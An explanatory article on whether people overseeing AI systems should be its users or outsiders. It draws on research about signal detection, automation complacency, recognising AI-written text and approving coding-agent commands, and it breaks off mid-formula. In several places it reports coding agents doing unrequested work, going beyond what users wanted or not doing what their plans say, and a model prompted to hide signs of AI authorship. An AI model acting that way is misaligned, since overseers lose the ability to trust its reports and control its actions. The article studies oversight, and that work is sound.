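# Should the people who oversee an AI system be its users or outsiders?

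## What separates a user from an outside overseer?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Hospitals, employers and online platforms rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk. Some overseers work with the system every day, while others never use it.

An AI system can have both a user and an outsider overseeing it. Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that highlights possible bleeding on CT scans of the head and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's marks, makes the diagnosis, and can overrule the tool. A clinical safety officer in the same hospital tracks the tool's error rate over weeks and months, without reading any scans, to look for drift, a change in performance after the tool has gone into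 service. The radiologist can catch a bleed the tool missed in time to treat the patient, while the officer can notice that misses have become more common, which no single scan would reveal.

### Oversight as a role

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of oversight meant to serve computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers alike. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it, so happening to spot a mistake does not make someone an overseer.

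Gaube and colleagues divide the setting into two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who do the work with it and the rules they follow. The oversight layer, which usually has several levels, contains the people who monitor the task layer and can change it. In real-time oversight, someone checks single outputs and can stop or correct them before they do harm, as the radiologist does. Systemic oversight means watching performance over many cases to retrain, redesign or restrict the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. The levels can pass problems to one another, and sometimes they must. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may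 struggle to recognise a malfunction that hospitals and developers could see at scale.

In this framework, "user" and "overseer" are roles, and one person can hold both. The radiologist belongs to the task layer when she reads a scan with the tool's help, and to the oversight layer when she overrides it or reports a pattern of errors. The roles overlap almost completely in air traffic control, another case that Gaube and colleagues work through. Controllers receive predicted flight paths and collision warnings from AI, and they oversee it each time they accept or override a suggestion. People who use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) are in a similar position. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they must pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and anticipating the possible consequences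 of its actions.

A person can use an AI system without overseeing it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot. The patient may use it daily, but nobody has made them responsible for its safety. One working group suggested that AI psychotherapy might need a control room from which staff could watch conversations and step in. Another discussed self-driving cars, where a remote overseer looks after a fleet and passengers can do little except contact that person. The remote overseer is an outsider who works in real time, so outside oversight isn't limited to audits after the event.

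Participants at the seminar drew the line in different places. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University used the term "everyday oversight" for users investigating and publicising the failures of algorithms on their own initiative. She said it brings out harms that formal audits often miss. It would not count as oversight under the definition of Gaube and colleagues, because no one has assigned these users the task and they usually cannot stop or change the system. Her cases still show that the people who know about a failure often lack the authority to act on it.

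The EU's AI Act permits both kinds of overseer without favouring either. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained in the Dagstuhl report that an organisation deploying a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They can be external third parties or employees who use the system for their work. The Act places no such duty on people who use AI privately.

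A *user-overseer* is an overseer who also regularly uses the system to get tasks done. An *outside overseer* does not rely on the system for their own work and took no part in producing the output under review.

### Four differences

"User" and "outsider" are the ends of a range, and many overseers fall between them. In the head-scan example, a senior radiologist audits her colleagues' diagnoses. She knows as much medicine as they do and may use the tool herself on other days, but she had no part in the diagnosis she is checking. Calling her either a user or an outsider would hide most of what matters about her, so it is more useful to ask about four things separately.

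*System familiarity* is experience of how this system, or ones like it, behaves and fails. *Domain knowledge* is expertise in the subject the system works on, such as radiology or the slang of an online community. People often confuse the two because experienced professionals tend to have both, but a radiologist on her first day with a new tool has only domain knowledge. Organisations already recruit for them separately. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that the overseer is typically either a domain expert, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or an oversight expert, who is trained in how AI fails. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that a doctor who chooses treatments with an AI system needs competence both in medicine and in working with the system, whereas the system's auditor may need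 advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

A third difference is the overseer's *stake in the outcome*. The radiologist saves time when she can rely on the tool, but she answers for the patient if it misleads her, so she has reasons both to rely on it and to check it. Outsiders have stakes too. Laux warns that an auditor who hopes for repeat business from an AI developer has a reason to please it.

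The fourth is the overseer's *part in the output under review*. Laux classifies overseers by whether they could have influenced the original decision. He calls those who could first-degree overseers, and his examples include doctors, judges and the content moderators at Meta who decide whether a post comes down. Second-degree overseers review or correct a decision that others have already made, as Meta's Oversight Board does when it hears appeals. A software developer who sets the score above which a bank's system rejects a card payment influences every rejection without using the system or seeing any customers, so by this test the developer is not a user but not really an outsider either.

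The four can combine freely, as five common kinds of overseer show. A crowd rater is paid to compare or score a model's answers, often to help train it. A hired attacker does *red teaming*, trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A volunteer moderator helps run an online community and checks what its automated filter removes. The entries below describe typical cases, and individuals will differ.

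| Overseer | System familiarity | Domain knowledge | Stake in the outcome | Part in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Grows with daily use | High | Own patient, time and liability | Makes the final decision |
| Crowd rater | Varies, often slight | Usually general | Pay for the task | None |
| Hired attacker | High for similar systems | Varies | Pay or reputation for finding faults | Writes the prompts |
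| External auditor | Methodical, from tests and records | Varies | Fee, and perhaps future contracts | None |
| Volunteer moderator | High, from regular use | High for this community | Belongs to the community | Often adjusts the filter |

No two rows match. The hired attacker is an especially awkward case, because he or she helps produce the bad output by writing the prompt but has good reason to want it exposed.

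The differences between users and outsiders matter because they can affect how effective an overseer is. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), an effective overseer needs sufficient power over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. System familiarity and domain knowledge affect access to the facts, and a stake in the outcome can affect intentions. Power, however, depends on what the organisation allows. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which watches over data protection in EU institutions, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group's independence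 was of little use because it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The four differences also make studies harder to interpret. If researchers find that either the radiologist or the safety officer detects more errors, they cannot tell which difference produced the result, because the two differ in all four ways. To isolate familiarity with the system, they would need, for example, equally trained radiologists, some who had used the tool for a year and some who had never seen it, all judging scans that none of them had reported on. Few studies come close to this, so it is worth checking whether each one varied use of the system, expertise in the subject or stake in the outcome.

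### Hits, misses and false alarms

The share of errors that overseers catch is not enough to show which of them oversees better, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, provides a way around this problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who check AI.

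Each output is either faulty or sound, and the overseer either objects to it or lets it pass. Objecting to a faulty output is a *hit*, and letting it pass is a *miss*. Objecting to a sound output is a *false alarm*, and letting it pass is a *correct rejection*. That last name is confusing here because the overseer rejects the idea that the output is faulty, not the output itself. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the overseer objects to.

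The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some impression of how likely a fault is. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap: some faulty outputs look fine and some sound ones look odd. Two separate things then determine the results. One is *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which measures how far apart the two groups lie in the overseer's mind. The other is the *response criterion*, the amount of evidence that the overseer needs before objecting. The formula for sensitivity is

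d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. An overseer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone who objects equally often to faulty and sound outputs has a d′ of 0, however many errors they catch.

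In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models rather than people acted as overseers. A hit rate of 99% came with a false-alarm rate of 58%, so the overseer caught nearly every wrong recommendation but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. The table compares these rates with those of two invented overseers and shows what each would do with 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected |
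|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from *Beyond Accuracy* | 99% | 58% | 2.12 | 99 | 522 |
| Invented overseer A | 85% | 14% | 2.12 | 85 | 126 |
| Invented overseer B | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 90 | 45 |

The first overseer has the highest hit rate because it objects more readily. It is no better than A at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and B is better than both. An overseer who suspects everything can also score a hit without identifying what is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also recorded whether each rejection of a faulty recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation had actually violated.

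People have confused sensitivity with criterion before. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how, in 1949, a president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement was puzzling until researchers found that it arose partly because the radiologists used different criteria. Similarly, factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed rather than because they have lost sensitivity, so a remedy meant to restore sensitivity would usually fail.

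Any comparison of users with outsiders can go wrong in the same way. An auditor whose reputation depends on finding faults may object on thin evidence, while a user with a deadline may let a doubtful output through. The auditor would then have the higher hit rate without being any better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and new instructions or incentives might close the gap where training would not. Familiarity and domain knowledge probably affect mainly sensitivity, and a stake in the outcome probably affects mainly the criterion, though a stake can also change how closely someone looks. A low criterion is sometimes appropriate. A hospital may reasonably want its overseers to object on thin evidence when a missed bleed could kill a patient and a false alarm only requires a second look.

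These terms also describe two well-known failings of people who work with machines. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. *Automation bias* is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who skims the scans that the tool has marked as clear is complacent, and her sensitivity on those scans drops, however skilled she is, because she has not gathered the evidence. She shows automation bias if she studies a scan, sees a faint shadow and dismisses it because the tool raised no alarm. Experiments can test whether regular use makes such lapses more common.

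d′ is hard to measure. Stanislaw and Todorov note that it is independent of the criterion only if the impressions made by faulty and sound outputs both follow bell curves with the same spread, and researchers cannot test this with simple yes-or-no judgements. Researchers must also know which outputs were faulty, including those nobody objected to. Some misses in a working hospital may never come to light, so an experiment with planted errors can measure sensitivity more cleanly than ordinary records can. Sensitivity to unfair outputs is even harder to measure. Whether a scan shows bleeding is a matter of fact, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that nobody can count hits and false alarms for unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness. If two overseers with different standards judge the same output and only one objects, the objection is a hit by that overseer's standard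 and a false alarm by the other's.

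## What does regular use teach an overseer?

People who use an AI system every day learn things about it that are hard to learn any other way, including which jobs it does badly, what its mistakes tend to look like, and what happens later when somebody relies on its output.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who oversee the coding agents they use, nearly all of them several times a week. One said that a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong helped in planning work with it. Another had noticed that after 30 minutes or an hour the agent starts doing things nobody asked for. A third had learned not to leave it alone on a project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere. An outsider who reviewed either piece of code alone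 might find nothing wrong, because the problem appears when the pieces have to work together.

Experience of this kind changes what developers do before the agent starts. One developer keeps a list of things the agent must never delete. Others have learned that an agent needs little instruction for a problem with a well-known solution but a great deal for a job with unusual risks. Such experience may also help explain why experienced users of coding agents interrupt them more often than newcomers do.

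People who know the subject but not the system have to guess where to look. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, subject experts overseeing an AI grader mostly began by regrading every test. Some groups then proposed checking only the tests where the AI was likely to fail, and they chose those with no marks, full marks or unusual answers. That was a sensible guess, but someone who had used the grader for a year might have known which tests it tended to get wrong.

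Interviews can't show whether users' beliefs about a system are true. Most of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did, and nobody tested their impressions. At least one common belief was doubtful. Several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it went on to do, but Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that agents do not always do what they say they are doing.

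### Frequent users can recognise AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, measured how well people recognize AI writing, a skill that regular use can teach. They paid freelancers to read 60 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers did not see the titles, received no feedback, and explained every decision in a paragraph.

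Five of the nine readers often used language models for writing or editing. The other four did not use them or used them only for other things. A hit means recognising an AI-written article, and a false alarm means mistaking a human-written article for an AI-written one.

| Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use AI for writing | 56.7% | 52.5% | 0.17 − 0.06 | 0.11 |
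| Five frequent users | 92.7% | 3.3% | 1.45 − (−1.84) | 3.29 |

The first group did barely better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the frequent users' 4.39. They called about 55% of the articles AI-written, and the frequent users called 48% AI-written. The gap in accuracy therefore comes from how well each group could tell AI-written articles from human-written ones, and has little to do with how readily they called an article AI-written.

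The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles. Half were AI-generated, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by GPT-4o with its sentences paraphrased, and by OpenAI's o1-Pro with and without instructions to hide the signs of AI writing. Across all 300 articles, the users' majority vote mislabeled one o1-Pro article, about a possible hidden planet, as human-written and no human-written articles as AI-generated.

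The users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They knew words that the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed lists that always had three items, quotations in which every expert sounded the same, and grammar that was too clean. One had spotted that the experts GPT-4o invented were often called Emily or Sarah, and 63% of its articles did contain one of those names. The other four readers also had theories about AI writing, but these were often wrong. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected humans to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, when humans make more. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they mistook many journalists' writing for AI's.

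These averages overstate what frequent use does for a typical person, because Russell and colleagues chose readers to find the upper limit of human ability. Only one of their first five readers did well, and that person edited AI text every day. They then recruited ten more people with a similar background and gave them five deliberately hard articles. Five people passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. The 92.7% therefore describes people selected partly for doing well on the same articles, and six of the eleven frequent users were not selected. The later 240 articles are a fairer test because the selection was over by then. On those, the five averaged 85.5% hits and 6.2% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.6, still very high.

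Their knowledge also went out of date. One of the five caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, and none of the disguised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on spotting typical AI words, mistook 30% of the human authors in the Claude batch for AI. Three others new to Claude did well, so some familiarity carries over from one model to the next, but an overseer can't count on it.

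It is unclear which kind of use matters. Three of the four weaker readers wrote, edited or taught English for a living, so skill with words was not enough. The fourth used language models daily, but worked in finance and operations. This suggests that the frequent users had learned from working on the models' prose, although four people are too few to settle it. A larger study, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. The researchers had predicted that people who used AI more often would do better, but found no such benefit. The passages were only about 100 words long, and the question about frequency covered any use of AI, so this result does not directly contradict the smaller study.

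Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of users with non-users on newer models. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants as a group could not distinguish news written by humans from the output of any of six models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written. It still relies on Russell and colleagues' result as evidence that some readers can recognize AI writing, and leaves open whether these reviewers can.

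A more serious limit for oversight is that recognising AI text is not the same as noticing that an AI is wrong, since an AI-written article can be entirely correct. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, and only 7% of the frequent users' explanations mentioned it. Finding errors may be much harder. In *EduPanel* (2026), subject experts checked an AI system that judges teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the d′ of 3.3, but the results of Russell and colleagues do not imply that their readers would have done better at finding errors.

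### Knowing the subject is a different skill

Experts in a subject do not seem to become familiar with an AI system automatically. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a survey of peer reviewers in human-computer interaction, who know well what an abstract in their field should look like. They were not significantly better than chance at telling which abstracts an AI had written.

Domain knowledge might still help people catch an AI's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers. Everyone first took a short course on praising students effectively, then judged whether tutors' remarks met the standard. GPT-4 labelled each remark "correct" or "incorrect", and the researchers arranged for 80% of the labels to be right. Sometimes it also highlighted phrases or gave written reasons.

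| What the AI showed | Followed wrong labels: tutors | Followed wrong labels: crowd | Rejected right labels: tutors | Rejected right labels: crowd | d′: tutors, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 0.41, 0.42 |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% | 0.44, 0.47 |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 0.34, 0.37 |
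| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 0.42, 0.39 |

When the AI gave only a label, the tutors followed wrong advice 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. When the AI added only written reasons, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The tutors also rejected more of the right labels, which makes their advantage look weaker still. If rejecting a wrong label counts as a hit, d′, a measure of sensitivity calculated from these rates, is almost the same for both groups in every condition. The tutors were readier to reject labels but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. Since most labels were right, this lowered their accuracy. Across all conditions, they judged 71.2% of the remarks correctly, compared with 74.7% for the crowd workers.

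The experiment does not show that expertise is useless. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the crowd workers, so the experiment compared two occupations without establishing that one group knew more about this task. The short course may have removed most of the difference between them. The groups also differed in age by 17 years on average, and Chen and colleagues did not separate people by their experience with AI.

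Earlier research found a similar pattern in radiology, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. An experiment cited by Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* is more favourable to experts. Domain experts adjusted their trust as they watched a system perform, while novices kept relying on it too much regardless of its accuracy.

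Two recent experiments measured subject knowledge and AI experience separately. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, those with AI experience switched to the AI's answer 32.3% of the time, against 40.2% for the others. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, those with AI experience switched 47.1% of the time, against 51.0%. Treating the correct switches as hits and the mistaken ones as false alarms gives a d′, a measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, of about 0.4 with AI experience and 0.3 without. Neither AI experience nor self-rated knowledge of the subject had a significant overall effect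 on whether people changed their minds.

Experience with AI made the most difference when the AI explained its suggestions in prose. When a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation, inexperienced participants switched from a correct first choice to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced participants. But bar charts misled the experienced group 59.0% of the time. Spillner and colleagues ask whether experienced people interpret explanations better or are just more sceptical, but their data can't show which. The analysis was exploratory, and "experience with AI" did not mean experience with this system.

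Jung and colleagues sorted 85 people into four groups by self-rated knowledge of home energy and self-rated AI literacy, then had them use ChatGPT to look for ways to cut a household's energy bill. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups. AI literacy accounted for that difference, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 at the usual threshold. The study measured how people worked with the model, not whether they caught its errors, so it provides little evidence about oversight. Neither experiment compared people with equal subject knowledge who had used one particular system for different lengths of time.

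### Use teaches little without feedback

Even long use may not reveal how reliable a system is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable assistant and 48% for the unreliable one. Five conversations are few, but participants who were given the answers still learned from them.

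The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues may have done so well without training because they learned the correct answers as they worked. Someone who edits ChatGPT's prose for a living knows which sentences came from ChatGPT. A developer who runs an agent's code often finds out within minutes whether it works. A radiologist, by contrast, may never hear about a bleed that the tool missed, so a safety officer who matches the tool's results against later diagnoses could know more about its misses than the people who use it every day.

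Outsiders can learn from labelled examples too. Half of the participants in the Czech study saw the right answer after each pair of passages. They scored 65.1%, against 55.4% for the rest, and they improved over just 17 pairs. Among those without feedback, the most confident answers were the least accurate. Milička and colleagues found no such overconfidence in the group that received feedback.

Written advice from users seems to convey only part of what they know. Russell and colleagues paid their five frequent users to list the clues they looked for, and turned the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that avoided every clue. Four of the five users still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles. GPT-4o, using the guidebook, caught 3% of them. The model's own weakness may explain some of that gap, but the users were clearly noticing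 things they had not written down. An auditor who reads users' reports without trying the system would probably miss some of the same things.

An outside overseer can bring domain knowledge without having used the system. For example, a member of an online community can read that community's slang correctly. To become familiar with the system itself, the outsider has to use it for a while or study records that show both what it did and whether it was right. Whenever a new model replaces the old one, users and outsiders will both have to relearn some of what they know about the system.

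## Does regular use make people stop checking?

Knowing how a system fails does little to help an overseer who no longer checks it. People who use a system every day mostly see it work, and they may come to check it less than its errors warrant. This is called automation complacency. Aviation psychologists were measuring it by the early 1990s, as automatic systems took over more of the flying and left pilots to monitor them.

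### Complacency in the flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to notice those themselves. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

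After about 20 minutes, people who had other work to do noticed far fewer of an automated routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. They were therefore able to see the malfunctions, but when they had other work, they seem to have shifted their attention away from the automated task.

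Most users who oversee an AI system have other work to do at the same time. A developer who watches a coding agent is also thinking about the program, and a radiologist has a diagnosis to make. But the experiment doesn't show that complacency grows over months of use. It lasted two hours, and it varied the routine's reliability and the participants' workload, not their experience.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency in both novices and experts, which simple practice did not overcome. Someone who knows both the field and the system may therefore stop checking too. A complacent expert could still find the fault by looking, unlike an endoscopist whose skill has declined after working with AI.

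People are more alert when a system is unreliable, but not fully alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

This kind of lapse is easy to count when people supervise coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to wait by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 the company changed the default for most subscribers to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company compared the classifier with people.

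Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the commands that the classifier let through, and the other 110 got past both.

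Testers also did worse after many prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Records of real use are consistent with this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, which is plausible because a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. But attentive users could produce the same figures. Most commands are harmless, and if 97% were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Users may also reject a plan only because they want to build something else.

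Many users have turned off some of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

The experiment shows that people can miss obvious dangers, but its design makes it hard to tell why. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command would have done them little harm. Developers might read more carefully if weeks of their own work were at risk, or less carefully if they had a deadline.

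Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their d′ is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, the rate at which real users reject prompts of all kinds, their d′ would have been about 0.9 early in a session and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, a large loss of sensitivity. But if their refusals of harmless commands fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, d′ would have stayed at 0.9 and only their criterion would have changed.

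Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. Even if it did, only testers who got through many prompts could have seen it late, and people who click quickly get through more prompts. The figures also describe a decline within one session. Anthropic did not report separate results for testers who used coding agents every day, so the experiment can't show what months of use would do.

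Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the classifier looks better when the people it replaces are careless. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded there that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The classifier also wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but there is no matching false-alarm rate for the testers.

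Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial test environment, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so people who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who don't.

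Even attentive users can approve a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. A user could read that prompt carefully and still not know whether to approve it. This problem probably explains less of Anthropic's result, because the commands in that test were clearly dangerous.

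*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Some skipped the review when they were short of time. Their approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, even if they did not trust the agent more. People behaved this way before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research which found that few people notice or understand the permission screens shown during software installation, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar ones.

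### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

In February 2026, six months before the change to auto mode, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

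Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users oversee the agent differently. A newcomer who approves every step can redirect the agent at any prompt, and so rarely needs to interrupt it. An experienced user lets it work and steps in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the experienced user may be the better overseer, because they can focus on the moments that need attention instead of on hundreds of harmless commands. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had learned when their agents tended to go wrong, so they could plausibly oversee them this way.

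The same numbers would appear if experienced users just trusted the agent more. Automatic approval removes the prompts at which a newcomer would have stopped a mistake, so users would have to interrupt the agent to make some of those corrections, even if they weren't paying closer attention. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more help. New users started with manual approval because it was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting and changing it.

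Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, the largest group, 32%, were cases where users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

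To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often the agent went wrong without anyone interrupting. Suppose every interruption was a correction. If newcomers' agents needed correction in 6% of turns and experienced users' agents in 20%, newcomers would catch five errors in six and experienced users fewer than half, despite interrupting almost twice as often. If both groups' agents needed correction in 10% of turns, the experienced users would be much better overseers. Anthropic's records include interruptions but not missed errors. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and some of them may have trusted it from the beginning.

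Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the drop in checking does not necessarily mean they became complacent.

### How often people use AI, and how much they trust it

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that frequent users of AI followed wrong advice about as often as other participants. If regular use alone made people less critical, frequent users should have followed it more often. Participants answered 30 science questions with help from a simulated AI. For each question, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their minds. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

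When a participant had initially disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the least frequent AI users switched to its answer 26.9% of the time, and the most frequent users 29.9%. All three frequency groups rejected correct advice at similar rates. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, d′, which measures how well participants told wrong advice from correct advice, was between 0.7 and 0.8 in every group.

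This result counts against a large general effect of using AI and agrees with Spillner and colleagues' experiment, in which AI experience made little overall difference. But it probably rests on small groups, since each condition had about 30 participants. The question about frequency covered AI in general, whereas complacency may develop towards one particular system. Participants also had to look at every answer, so the experiment tested for automation bias, not complacency.

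Participants' trust in the AI at a given moment mattered more than how often they used AI. In a second task, Srinivasan and Thomason found that medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but 8% when it was lower. However, the doctors also rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. Lower trust seems, at least in part, to make people object more readily whether the AI is right or wrong, so lowering trust would not necessarily make them better overseers.

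Haste explains some of the errors. In the science task, people with high trust followed wrong advice less often when the researchers made them wait ten seconds before giving a final answer, even though the pause gave them no new information.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

An overseer who checks a very reliable system as often as a poor one wastes time. According to signal detection theory, how readily someone should object depends on how common faults are.

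Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty. The overseer looks at an output and gets some impression of it, such as an odd shadow on a scan or an unfamiliar command. Objecting is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the output pass is greater than the expected cost of objecting:

p × P(impression | faulty) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × P(impression | sound) × cost of a false alarm

Here P(impression | faulty) is the probability of getting that impression from a faulty output. Dividing both sides gives

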